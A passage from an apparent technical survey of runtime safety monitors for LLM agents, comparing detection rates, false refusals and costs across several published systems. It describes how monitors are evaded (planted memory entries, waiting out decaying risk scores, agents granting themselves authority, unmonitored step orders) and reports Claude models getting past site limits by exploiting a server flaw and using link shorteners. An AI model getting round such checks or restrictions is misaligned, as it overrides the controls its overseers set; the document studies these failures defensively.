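If P is this matrix, the chance of a violation within h steps from level i is an entry in the matrix multiplied by itself h times:

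Pr(violated within h steps, starting from i) = [Pʰ]ᵢ,violated

For two steps from "mild", three routes matter. The agent can violate at once (0.13), stay at mild and then violate (0.74 × 0.13), or move to elevated and then violate (0.13 × 0.07):

0.13 + 0.096 + 0.009 = 0.235

The chance from "mild" is about 24 percent within two steps and 46 percent within five. The chance within five steps is lower from "critical", at 30 percent, because the matrix pools different kinds of work. Agents often reach "mild" in communication tasks, where violations are common, but they reach "critical" in every kind of task.

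Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore made a separate matrix for each of four kinds of task. In communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85 percent chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5 percent at every level. Before each action, the monitor updates the agent's level, looks up the probability of a violation for that kind of task, and intervenes if the probability exceeds a threshold.

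They collected 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and kept 72 for testing, 38 with a violation and 34 without:

| Monitor | Violating runs detected (95% interval) | Safe runs flagged (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% (83–99) | 11.8% (5–27) |
| Language model judging single steps | 52.6% (37–68) | 38.2% (24–55) |
| Language model with the last three actions | 57.9% (42–72) | 47.1% (31–63) |
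| Keyword rules | 44.7% (30–60) | 55.9% (39–71) |

SafetyDrift warned 3.7 steps ahead on average. Giving the language model three past actions made it flag more runs of both kinds, so that short history did not help it tell them apart.

The comparison is less impressive than it seems, because the kind of task almost determines the outcome. In the full collection, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs contained a violation, compared with only 6 of the other 157. A test set with the same proportions would have about 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 4 of them safe. A monitor that flagged only these 40 runs would detect 36 of the 38 violating runs and flag 4 of the 34 safe ones, the same rates as SafetyDrift. The running state may still improve the timing of a warning, but these results don't show that it improves detection.

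The definition of a violation also favors SafetyDrift. The same classifier produced both the monitor's state and most of the test labels, and it considers tools and file types but not the content of a message. If an agent removed all personal details before sending an email, the run could still count as a violation, and a language model that rightly allowed the email would be marked as having missed a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate. The state also doesn't record the recipient, so in the clinic, sending a summary to the patient's own doctor would count as a violation, just like sending it to his employer.

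### Does every agent eventually break a rule?

Dhodapkar and Pishori calculate that an unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation with probability 1, whatever level it starts from. This follows from the design of their model, in which "violated" is the only level where a run can end and every other level can lead to it in one or a few steps. An agent at "critical" avoids a violation for h steps with probability 0.93ʰ, which is below 3 percent after 50 steps and goes to zero as h grows.

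Real agents finish their tasks and stop. The recorded runs had 8 steps on average and at most 25, and only 186 of the 357 contained a violation. If the model had a level for "task finished", the certainty would disappear. For example, if an agent at "critical" had a 7 percent chance of a violation and a 14 percent chance of finishing at each step, the chance that it would ever commit a violation would be

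0.07 / (0.07 + 0.14) = 1/3

Dhodapkar and Pishori note that the result applies to agents that run indefinitely, and that the probability within the expected length of a task is more useful. The calculation supports limiting how long an agent runs without supervision, but it is not evidence that every agent misbehaves.

### A medical flight with ammunition aboard

The monitor in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fuller record than SafetyDrift. It turns every call and result into an event with a time, an actor and content. It then applies spatial rules about where things are or may go, temporal rules about the order in which things must happen, and textual rules about what a document contains.

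Their main example is a simulated agent that plans medical evacuation flights in a war. An aircraft with the protective medical marking may carry only what its medical function requires. This is a legal rule with an obvious ethical purpose, since soldiers who find ammunition on marked aircraft may stop sparing the wounded. The agent makes four calls:

1. It requests the protective marking for a flight, and the marking is in force from then on.
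2. It plans a route across the front line, which is lawful for a protected flight.
3. It amends the cargo list. The structured field still contains only the word "cargo", but the free text mentions ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

Marking a flight, carrying ammunition and crossing the line are each lawful, so no call breaks a rule by itself. The monitor blocks the fourth call by combining spatial, temporal and textual evidence. The spatial part detects that the aircraft is about to leave friendly airspace, which triggers the rule on markings. The temporal part detects that the marking is still valid, and the textual part detects the ammunition. The crossing could also be perfidy, the betrayal of an enemy's trust through a false claim to protection, but that depends on intent, which a monitor can't establish.

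The monitor tests each call on a copy of its world model before allowing it. This matters most for calls that make later harm possible. The model includes a map of computers and the channels between them, and a rule forbids any path from a casualty's record to a place that isn't permitted to have it. If the agent proposes to open a data channel to a partner, the monitor adds the channel to the copy, detects that a record could now reach the partner, and blocks the call before any data moves.

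The same method could solve the clinic's problem with forwarded mail. On the copy, forwarding would create a path from the doctor's clinic mailbox to her private webmail. If the mailbox already contained patients' summaries, the monitor would block the forwarding. If it contained none, the monitor would allow the forwarding but block the first summary sent to the mailbox. This would work only if the mail system reported its forwarding settings to the monitor.

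### Removing one kind of rule at a time

Kekatos and colleagues designed nine runs that lead to a prohibited outcome and nine acceptable ones, then switched off parts of the monitor. In their simulation, they counted how often the prohibited outcome still occurred:

| Rules in use | Prohibited outcomes reached | Acceptable runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Spatial, temporal or textual alone | 7 of 9 each | 0 of 9 |
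| Spatial and temporal | 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Temporal and textual | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Spatial and textual | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, blocking definite violations | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, blocking presumed violations too | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Check on single calls, without memory | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The main comparison is between the last two rows. The check on single calls refused any release, transfer or deletion of a casualty's record. It let 67 percent of the prohibited outcomes through, because many did not involve such calls. It also refused 33 percent of the acceptable runs, because it could not detect that a commander had already authorized a release.

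The textual part searches documents for a fixed list of suspicious words. A match suggests a violation but doesn't prove one, so the violation is called "presumed". In one of the nine prohibited runs, such a match was the only sign that a record contained personal details. The default setting passes these cases to a human operator, and that run appears in the table as a failure.

Nine runs are too few for a firm estimate. With 0 errors in 9 runs, the 95 percent interval for the true error rate extends to 29.9 percent. Kekatos and colleagues therefore generated 400 more runs in each of two military settings by varying distances, delays, permissions and the wording of documents. The full monitor again made no errors, with intervals up to 1.8 percent for missed violations and 2.0 percent for false refusals. These runs also exposed a bug that the nine hand-written acceptable runs had not revealed.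 At first, the monitor refused all 33 legitimate requests to open a data feed, because two parts of the program looked up the same permission under different names.

The generated runs vary seven scenarios that Kekatos and colleagues wrote with their own rules in mind, so the narrow intervals don't cover unfamiliar kinds of harm. They acknowledge that such a suite makes the monitor look better, and that a paraphrase would get past the word list. The second setting, military supply, gave identical results, but it adds no independent evidence because they had copied its attacks from the medical ones to test whether the method transfers. They also built their own single-call check instead of testing a published system.

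In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, another group with several of the same members (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) wrote five general history-based rules and tested them on attacks that other researchers had recorded. The rules require an approval before any deletion, payment, outside message or similar risky action. They flagged about 70 percent of the attacks in two collections, but also 29 percent of harmless runs in one of them. The recordings rarely include approvals, so the rules flagged almost every risky action, as a check without memory would.

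Where the recordings contained useful history, using it reduced false alarms. One rule, much like the payment rule in *NOMOS*, flagged payments only when the recipient was missing from the account's history. It flagged 24 percent of harmless banking runs, compared with 44 percent for a rule that flagged every unapproved payment. Its detection rate was also lower, at 70 percent compared with 79 percent. There were only 25 harmless runs, but a larger sample of 700 showed the same pattern, with 75 fewer false alarms and no new ones.

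### Monitors that learn from whole sequences

A word list can't reliably recognize a cruel message or a disguised diagnosis. A neural network may do better, though it lacks the guarantee of a rule-based check. It can also take the earlier steps as text input, so no one has to decide in advance which facts to store.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small, 4-billion-parameter model to judge each proposed tool call against the user's request and everything that has happened since. It generates training runs in matched groups. In one run, the agent takes a harmful step, perhaps by obeying an instruction hidden in a document. In others, the history is the same up to that step, but the agent declines or finds a safe way to continue. Another run uses the same tools for harmless work, so that the model doesn't learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger.

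After initial training, StepGuard was too strict. It judged 91 percent of unsafe cases correctly but only 69 percent of safe ones. Zheng and colleagues then gave more weight during training to whichever group the model was judging less accurately. Accuracy rose to 78 percent on safe cases and fell to 86 percent on unsafe ones.

StepGuard was also tested on working agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through hidden instructions, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 25.1 to 1.2 percent, while the share of ordinary tasks completed stayed at about 90 percent. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark, successful attacks fell from 21.2 to 9.3 percent and completed tasks from 73.3 to 66.7 percent. On AgentHarm, where users themselves ask for harmful things, the score for malicious behavior fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate for harmless tasks fell more sharply than on the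 other benchmarks, from 70.9 to 52.8 percent. AgentHarm is closer to a test of ethics because the monitor has to identify requests that are wrong rather than requests that someone has tampered with.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, added the question of when to intervene. Their monitor can answer "continue", "ask" or "stop". For training, they marked three points in each harmful run:

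- s is the step where evidence of the risk first appears.
- b is the step that breaks the rule.
- h is the last step at which stopping the agent would still prevent the harm.

The points always satisfy s ≤ b ≤ h. During training, the monitor earns the highest reward for continuing before s, asking from s until b, and stopping from b to h. Suppose a patient's brother asks the clinic's assistant for her test results. When the assistant opens the results for him, the monitor should have it ask whether she has agreed. If the assistant starts to send them without an answer, the monitor should stop it. Stopping it as soon as the brother wrote would be too early, because he might only need the clinic's phone number.

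Gu and colleagues compared monitors on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks:

| Monitor | Harmful runs not stopped in time | Harmless runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% |

AgentDoG has the lowest figure in the first column because it flags most runs, harmful or not. The smaller StepSafe model did better than StepGuard on both measures. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model without this training, did better than either StepSafe model but still failed to stop nearly one in five harmful runs.

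StepSafe was particularly good at timing its interventions. On 1,260 harmful runs, the larger model first intervened at exactly the last useful step in 29 percent of cases, more often than any other open model, and failed to intervene in time in 11 percent. But a language model chose the three points in each run, and a second model checked those choices only for the training data, so the timing figures depend on the accuracy of those choices. The test runs were also short, with few actions before the harm, so they are weak evidence about an assistant whose mistakes build up over a whole day.

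StepSafe's training labels include missing consent, unfair treatment and misleading claims, which makes it one of the more ethics-focused monitors in this field. Its overall figures combine these cases with security attacks, so its accuracy on the ethical cases alone could be higher or lower.

### What memory leaves unsolved

A monitor can remember every step and still have no rule against the harm. In one of the collections that Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues used, 136 of 483 attacks ended in an action that none of their five rules covered, such as a change to a calendar or a spam filter. On another collection, the rules detected only 24 percent of harmful runs, because most of the harm was in what the agent wrote, such as unsafe advice. Learned monitors also have gaps. Gu and colleagues report that their training data contain almost no examples of environmental harm or faulty policies.

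A monitor that tracks labels also preserves labeling mistakes. If a summary of a patient's record is labeled "public", the monitor will allow it to go anywhere. Labels from a trusted source solve only part of this problem. When Kekatos and colleagues supplied correct labels but switched off the textual rules, three of the nine prohibited outcomes still occurred, partly because nobody can label a document before the agent writes it.

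An attacker can write false entries into the memory. In the banking test, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues planted a line of text that made the attacker's account look like a past recipient. The line reversed the verdict in 94 percent of the runs that the rule had flagged. They then changed the rule to accept an account only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. The planted line no longer worked, and the rule detected as many attacks as before. The agent can also create false entries. The medical-flight agent could at first grant itself the authority to release a record, which satisfied the temporal rule. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by recording who had issued each permission and ignoring any issued by the agent.

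Many monitors also keep no memory between sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that spread their instructions over more than 50 sessions, with one harmless-looking fragment in each. The same problem can arise without an attacker. If two researchers each ask the clinic for one of the totals that together reveal a patient's diagnosis, a monitor with a separate memory for each user will allow both requests, and the researchers can later learn the diagnosis by comparing notes. A shared memory could catch the second request, but the clinic would then have to refuse a researcher whose only request was harmless by itself.

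Letting old evidence fade is risky as well. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves that if a monitor's risk score shrinks by a fixed proportion over time, a patient attacker can wait for a constant period and then continue. For example, if the score starts at 1, falls by 10 percent a day, and blocks risky actions while it is at least 0.5, the attacker has to wait seven days:

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

A check that never forgets has the opposite drawback. Data exposure in SafetyDrift can only rise, so after one record is opened, every later email counts as a violation. The two-state rule for notes.txt has the same fault. Tracking which information went into which message would avoid this, but that is hard when a language model has rewritten the text. Remembering the sequence also doesn't help the monitor stop actions that never pass through it.

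## What does checking every step cost?

A monitor delays each step slightly, sometimes blocks an acceptable one, and requires people to write and maintain its rules. The logic is usually fast to check. Most of the delay comes from language models that translate or judge text, and from agents that retry after a refusal. False refusals and human labour may well be greater burdens than the delay, but researchers have measured them less carefully.

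### How the computation grows

Computer scientists describe the cost of a computation by how fast it grows, in the worst case, as the problem gets bigger:

| Kind of check | Growth in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Defeasible logic without variables | In proportion to the size of the rule set |
| Past-time rules, such as "consent came first" | The same work for each new step, however long the run |
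| Datalog rules, as in FORGE | Polynomial in the number of stored facts, for a fixed set of rules |
| Propositional solving | Exponential in the number of true-or-false statements, with known methods |
| First-order entailment | No limit, and the program may never finish |
| Computing a shield | In proportion to the number of states and moves, but the number of states grows exponentially with the facts that describe them |
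| Judging a whole plan by its consequences | Exponential in the number of actions, or faster if their order matters |

Michael Maher proved the result for defeasible logic in 2001. It holds for rules about particular people and things, but the clinic's rule on outsiders covers any record and any recipient. With 10,000 patients and 500 addresses, that rule becomes five million rules, one for each pair. The Pac-Man supervisor avoids this by generating only the rules that matter in the current position. The clinic could likewise generate only the rules for the patient and recipient in a proposed message.

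A past-time rule is cheap because the monitor doesn't have to reread the trace. To check that consent came first, it keeps a single yes-or-no value and updates it at every step:

consentSoFar(now) = consentSoFar(previous step) ∨ consent(now)

In Kekatos and colleagues' medical-flight monitor, checking such rules takes a table lookup. Rules about where a record could travel take more work because each requires a shortest-path search through the map of locations and channels.

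Propositional solvers can be very slow in the worst case, but in practice they skip most combinations and solve many real problems quickly. First-order logic is harder to check because no program can always determine whether one statement follows from others, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936. If the statement does follow, a program can eventually find a proof, but if it doesn't, the program may search forever. A checker for written reasoning therefore needs a time limit, and it may wrongly refuse a valid step that it can't verify in time.

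The slow part of using a shield is computing it, which happens before the run, when nobody is waiting. Each step then needs only a lookup. A clinic described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, which a computer can handle, but each additional fact doubles that number.

### Why whole plans are so hard to judge

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) uses a salad bar to explain the difficulty. If you judge each ingredient on its own, 30 ingredients take 30 tastings. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple can each be delicious and still taste terrible together, so you have to taste every combination to be sure of finding the best salad. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, which would take about 34 years to taste at one per second.

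Actions combine in the same way, but their order can matter too, as with the doctor's forwarded mail. Four actions make 15 possible plans if order is irrelevant and 64 if it matters. With ten actions, the numbers are 1,023 and nearly ten million.

The do-no-harm principle of Lindner and colleagues has this problem even when there is only one plan to judge. Applying it means checking whether leaving out some of the plan's actions would have prevented the harm. A plan of 50 actions has about 1.1 quadrillion shorter versions, and testing them all at a microsecond each would take 36 years. Their act-deontology needs only 50 tests, one per action. Utilitarianism is harder still to check, because it compares the plan's outcome with the best that any plan could reach, including plans nobody has proposed.

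These are worst cases. If only ten of the 50 actions could affect the harm, the test would need to cover only 1,023 shorter versions and would take about a millisecond. But the count also assumes that the outcome of each version is already known. Stenseke points out that computing outcomes from a network of causes is intractable in general, even approximately, though it is easy when each event depends only on the one before it. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, which rules out a program that always finds the best plan but not one that enforces the clinic's three rules.

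### Measured time

The published timings cover very different amounts of work:

| Check | Time | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | Under 0.001 ms per step | The language model that classifies 15% of steps |
| NOMOS gate | 0.003 ms per call | The agent's next attempt after a refusal |
| Medical-flight monitor | 0.0052 ms per event | Model inference and network traffic |
| FORGE, at the server | 0.19 ms per call | Work on the agent's side and data transport |
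| FORGE, at the client | 0.72 ms per call | The agent's next attempt after a refusal |
| Pro2Guard | 5–28 ms | Unclear, as the figure is second-hand |
| Language-model judge, one step | 588 ms per step | The agent's next attempt after a refusal |
| Language-model judge, with the last three actions | 646 ms per step | The agent's next attempt after a refusal |
| Language-model verifier for NOMOS | 15.8 s more per conversation than with the gate | Nothing, but it includes any change in the length of the conversation |

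The FORGE figures are medians from a test with 32 agents running at once. The figures for SafetyDrift, Pro2Guard and the language-model judge come from Dhodapkar and Pishori.

SafetyDrift's figure is the most misleading. Its lookup is almost instant, but rules can classify only 85 percent of the agent's actions, and Claude Haiku, a small language model, classifies the rest. If each of those calls takes as long as the judge's 588 ms, which also came from Claude Haiku, the average step costs

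0.15 × 588 ms ≈ 88 ms

That is tens of thousands of times longer than the lookup.

Translation has the same effect in VeriCoT. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy and pass rate rather than speed, but their procedure allows a rough time estimate. The sentence about Charlie's age takes about five model calls. Three translate the sentence, because the model first has to add a term for age, and two find and translate the missing premise. At the judge's speed, these calls would take about three seconds, and probably longer, because a translation is longer than a verdict. The solver also runs several times, but it usually takes milliseconds on a problem this small. Fifty such sentences would take at least two and a half minutes, nearly all of it on model calls.

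A check that uses no language model can still slow a run, because the agent uses one to retry after a block. In the drug-research test by Palumbo and colleagues, average run time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the cost per run from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. FORGE blocked 40 lookups in 15 runs, so each block and the retry after it added about three seconds, thousands of times longer than the check itself. On the airline tasks, where blocks were rarer, run time rose from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds, and in the shop there was no measurable slowdown.

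The same pattern holds for *NOMOS*. Its gate needs microseconds per decision, but conversations averaged 21.3 seconds with the gate and 20.1 without it. With the language-model verifier, they averaged 37.1 seconds, even though the verifier judged only proposed database changes, fewer than two per conversation.

### How false refusals add up

Suppose a monitor wrongly stops a fraction f of acceptable steps. If its mistakes are independent of one another, an acceptable run of n steps gets through untouched with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. So

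Pr(at least one false refusal) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1 percent and n = 50:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

A monitor that wrongly stops 1 percent of acceptable steps would interrupt about 39 percent of acceptable runs. To interrupt fewer than 5 percent of those runs, it could wrongly stop only about one acceptable step in a thousand.

Published false-alarm rates often apply to whole runs, so they look worse than per-step rates. SafetyDrift flagged 11.8 percent of its safe runs, and runs in that study averaged about eight steps. If mistakes were independent, the false-alarm rate would be about 1.5 percent per step, which gives a 53 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 50 steps. That estimate is very rough, because SafetyDrift's verdict depends heavily on the kind of task.

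Real mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose a monitor misreads one run in 50 and wrongly stops half of that run's steps, but makes no other mistakes. Its average false refusal rate is still 1 percent per step, but only 2 percent of runs have any false refusals. If no two mistakes fell in the same run, up to 50 percent of runs would have one. Clustering changes how many runs are affected, but the average is 0.5 false refusals per run in every case.

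*NOMOS* gives an example of such a cluster. The airline's policy forbids changing the flights of a basic economy booking but lets the customer upgrade the cabin. The compiled rule blocked both. In a replay of successful conversations recorded without the gate, the rule refused 15 calls. All were attempts to change only the cabin, and 14 came from a single task. At least four of the refusals were wrong.

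Whether a refusal counts as false can also depend on how someone reads the policy. The developers showed a stronger language model 109 refused calls from that replay and a similar replay for the shop, and it classified 57 of them as permitted. For 48 of those 57, the answer depended on whether one yes from the customer covers several changes. Of the other nine, the records supported the gate in six cases and the language model in three.

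False refusals become much more common when an agent has to act on something it has read. On AgentDojo, *NOMOS* refused payments and messages to recipients the user hadn't named. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. The gate refuses the payment every time, so an average rate of 1 percent would be no comfort to this user. With no attacker present, task success fell by different amounts depending on the kind of work:

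| Kind of task | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office work | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Workplace chat | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The drops in travel and banking could be due to chance, but the other two could not. Palumbo and colleagues also found that success on harmless AgentDojo tasks fell from 83.7 to 62.5 percent with FORGE's own rules, and to 33.2 percent with stricter rules that blocked most actions once the agent had read untrusted text.

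The clinic would have the same difficulty if a doctor asked the assistant to reply to the specialist who wrote a referral letter. The specialist's address may appear only in the letter, and an attacker could have planted a false address there. A directory of approved specialists would solve most such cases, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

### The work of writing rules

*NOMOS* lists the cost of its hand-written rules as "engineer time", without giving the number of hours. Its automatic method used a language model to turn the airline's policy into rules in 40 calls, which cost nothing on a local model and $1.02 on a hosted one. But people first had to define 34 conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy", across three businesses and write a small program to test each one.

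The model's draft rules also needed repair. A program found defects in 37 percent of those for the airline and 13 percent of those for the shop. For example, the shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer first, but one draft blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the tools that identify customers. A clinic could make the same mistake by forbidding the assistant to open any file before confirming consent, when the consent form is itself in a file. In a separate test without the repairs, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could never have worked.

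Some bad rules run without errors. A phone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model's rule instead blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue. The developers caught the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The replay was automatic, but it requires recordings of an agent at work, and a clinic with a new assistant would have none.

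An audit of 160 calls from the shop and the airline found two gaps in the hand-written rules used in *NOMOS* to count the shop's violations. One gap concerned refunds to the wrong card. Filling both gaps raised the shop's measured violation rate with the gate from 3.3 to 6.9 percent.

Adapting an existing framework to a new field can be easy. Kekatos and colleagues moved their monitor from medical flights to military supply with about 40 lines of new content, though the two fields have much in common. They had more trouble with the tools, because three of them, including one that copies records, could put a record in a forbidden place without triggering the rule against it. The team found each gap by accident, then wrote a test that tries a forbidden placement with every tool that can place a record. A clinic would need to rerun a test like this whenever it gave the assistant a new tool.

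### A budget for 50 steps

Suppose the clinic's assistant takes 50 steps in a morning. It opens ten records, sends five messages, and spends the other 35 steps on drafts and calendar searches. The clinic considers three designs:

- Symbolic rules check every step, with FORGE's client time of 0.72 ms.
- A language model judges every step, at 588 ms each.
- Symbolic rules check every step, and a language model also reads the five outgoing messages.

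Assume that the symbolic rules wrongly stop 0.1 percent of acceptable steps and the language model 1 percent, that mistakes are independent, and that a member of staff needs two minutes to sort out each false refusal. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for a clinic:

| Design | Checking time per run | Chance of at least one false refusal | Staff time per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
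| Symbolic rules | 0.04 s | 4.9% | 1.7 hours |
| Language model | 29 s | 39% | 17 hours |
| Symbolic rules, plus a language model for messages | 3 s | 9.5% | 3.3 hours |

With these numbers, symbolic rules save about 15 hours of staff time per 1,000 runs compared with the language model. If the rules took 60 hours to write and test, they would make up that time after about 4,000 runs. But they can't detect a cruel message to a frightened patient, so the combined design is probably worth its extra three seconds.

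The result depends much more on the error rates than on the speeds. If the symbolic rules also wrongly stopped 1 percent of steps, the chance of a false refusal would be 39 percent with symbolic rules alone and 42 percent with the combined design, the highest of the three designs.

### Checking only the steps that matter

The clinic could also check only the steps with serious consequences. Many monitors already do this to some extent. *NOMOS* requires a customer's confirmation only before a change, because otherwise an agent would need permission even to look up a flight time. But in the clinic, reading can be a serious step, since opening a record without consent breaks a rule even if nothing else happens. The clinic would therefore need to check the ten records as well as the five messages.

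With symbolic rules, checking 15 steps instead of 50 would save 25 milliseconds, too little for anyone to notice. With the language-model judge, the same reduction would cut the waiting time from 29 to 9 seconds and the chance of a false refusal from 39 to 14 percent.

The list of dangerous actions may leave something out. In the *NOMOS* shop test, the compiled confirmation rule didn't cover the tool that changes a customer's stored address. This gap accounts for 13 of the 40 violations that got past the gate. Setting up mail forwarding caused one of the clinic's leaks, but few people would think to put it on the list.

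A system that skips a check should still record the step. The medical-flight monitor records every call but runs its slower search only when a call involves a location or moves a record. The clinic could similarly record all 50 steps, run the fast rules on each, and use the language model only for messages that nobody can take back.

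## What does the neural part do after a refusal?

A refusal stops one step, but the system usually keeps running. Whether the refusal prevents harm depends on what the neural part proposes next. Suppose the clinic's monitor has just blocked a patient's summary on its way to a doctor's private webmail. The assistant could continue in four ways:

1. It stops and tells the doctor that it can't send the summary.
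2. It asks a person, such as the clinic's privacy officer, to decide.
3. It finds a compliant route and sends the summary to her clinic address.
4. It reaches the same end by another route, perhaps by pasting the summary into a calendar invitation to her webmail address.

If the monitor doesn't check invitations, the fourth option puts the summary outside the clinic, even though the refusal was correct.

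Stopping is the easiest option to enforce because it doesn't depend on what the neural part does next. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard that does this in tests of Anthropic's own models. When a classifier flags an attempt to escape the test environment, the safeguard blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A symbolic monitor could do the same. But a clinic could hardly end the whole task after every refusal, because a doctor would then lose the rest of the work with each false refusal.

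### A planner that accepts the refusal

Kekatos and colleagues tested how often a planner can find a compliant route, using their medical-flight monitor. In each of 400 simulated episodes, a planner chose a medical facility for an urgent casualty and sent the casualty's record there. The planner was a fixed program without a neural network, so that the monitor would be the only difference between runs. It had the travel times but not the rules on who may receive a record, and it tried the fastest facility first. After a refusal, it used the monitor's reason:

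- If the record was going to the wrong place, the planner tried the next facility.
- If an earlier step was missing, it asked for authority to release the record and tried again.

The episodes varied at random in whether the fastest facility was forbidden, whether any permitted facility was reachable, whether command had already authorized the release, and whether the record contained protected health information.

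| Outcome | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Episodes in which the record arrived | 100% | 85.0% |

The monitor refused at least one call in 308 episodes, and 248 of these (80.5 percent) still ended in a compliant delivery. Refusals added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning. In the other 60 episodes, the planner stopped because it could not reach any permitted facility, and the monitor correctly prevented these deliveries.

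The recovery rate mostly reflects how the researchers set up the episodes. The planner had the right response to each kind of refusal built in, and it recovered whenever a permitted facility was reachable. Its requests for authority apparently always succeeded, whereas a real commander might say no or answer too late. The planner also did not look for ways around the rules. The experiment shows that the monitor leaves a cooperative planner enough permitted actions to finish its task, but not that a language model would cooperate.

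Kekatos and colleagues also ran a smaller test with a language model, Llama 3.2 3B. They gave it 12 episodes in each of four conditions, with and without the monitor and with and without a planted malicious instruction:

| Episodes | Prohibited outcome without monitor | Prohibited outcome with monitor | Calls refused per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a planted instruction | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2.4 |
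| Without one | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4.6 |

About two thirds of the refusals fell on episodes without an attack, nearly all of which would have ended harmlessly anyway. The model could often plan around a refused call, so a refusal didn't necessarily ruin the episode. Some refusals may also be repeats, since proposing the same blocked call three times counts as three refusals. The sample is very small, so the true rate of prohibited outcomes under attack with the monitor could be as high as 24 percent. A larger model might also respond to refusals differently.

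### Refusals that give a reason

In both tests, the planner received a reason with each refusal. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much giving reasons helps. Its system enforces rules inside the operating system of the computer a coding agent uses, so it can also catch a forbidden command hidden in a script. The rules are engineering policies, such as running the tests before committing a code change.

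The researchers replayed 114 runs that broke a rule and let an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B continue each for up to five more steps. When the system named the broken rule and a remedy, the agent complied in 86 of the 88 runs in which the system had caught the violation (97.7 percent). When the system returned only a generic error, the agent complied in 27 of 86 (31.4 percent). The difference is too large to dismiss, although a language model judged compliance and five steps leave little time for a workaround.

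The explanations also led to more wrongful disruptions. Of 76 runs that had followed the rules, the system disrupted 18 when it gave explanations and one when it did not. Most of these errors came from rules that were too broad. The agent may have obeyed mistaken explanations when it would have ignored an error message with no explanation.

An explanation could also help an attacker find a way past the monitor. Kekatos and colleagues tested this and found no effect, though their sample was small.

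Repeated attempts are a problem of their own when a language model does the checking. Suppose it misses 5 percent of reworded versions of a forbidden message, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of ten versions gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With a limit of three attempts, the chance is about 14 percent. A rule about the recipient's address doesn't have this weakness, because rewording the message leaves the address unchanged.

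### Working around a restriction

An agent can get around a rule without an attacker's help. In one live run of Kekatos and colleagues' simulation, the agent stumbled on an order of steps that the monitor didn't cover. The monitor blocked the agent from opening a data channel to a forbidden place if a protected record already existed, but no rule applied if the agent opened the channel first and created the record afterwards. The developers then closed this gap.

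More capable models have done similar things on real websites. In October 2026, Anthropic reported unintended actions by Claude models during tests and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company calls most of this behavior persistence, meaning that when Claude couldn't do a task as instructed, it looked for a way past the obstacle instead of stopping. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run the calculation. Several models used free link shorteners to get past a limit on web address length that Anthropic had set on some tools to block attacks.

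The models in these cases ran into error messages, instructions and tool limits, not verdicts from a rule-based monitor, and they were not part of neuro-symbolic systems. The report also collects cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often Claude stops when it should. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic publicly said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The cases are still good evidence that a capable model may treat a restriction as an obstacle to get around, so a clinic shouldn't assume that its assistant will give up after a refusal.

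Training may contribute to these workarounds. The Russian article *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) compares them to reward hacking, in which a model meets the formal criterion for success in a way its developers didn't intend. It adds that Anthropic is reviewing its training environments so that they don't reward models for bypassing restrictions.

### Learning from verdicts

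Developers can also use a monitor's verdicts in training, so that the agent proposes fewer forbidden steps in the first place. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, did this with the theorem prover from the Pac-Man supervisor. During practice, the prover tests each move the agent makes, and a second reward function records the verdict:

R_norm(s, a) = −1 if the prover derives that a is forbidden in state s, and 0 otherwise

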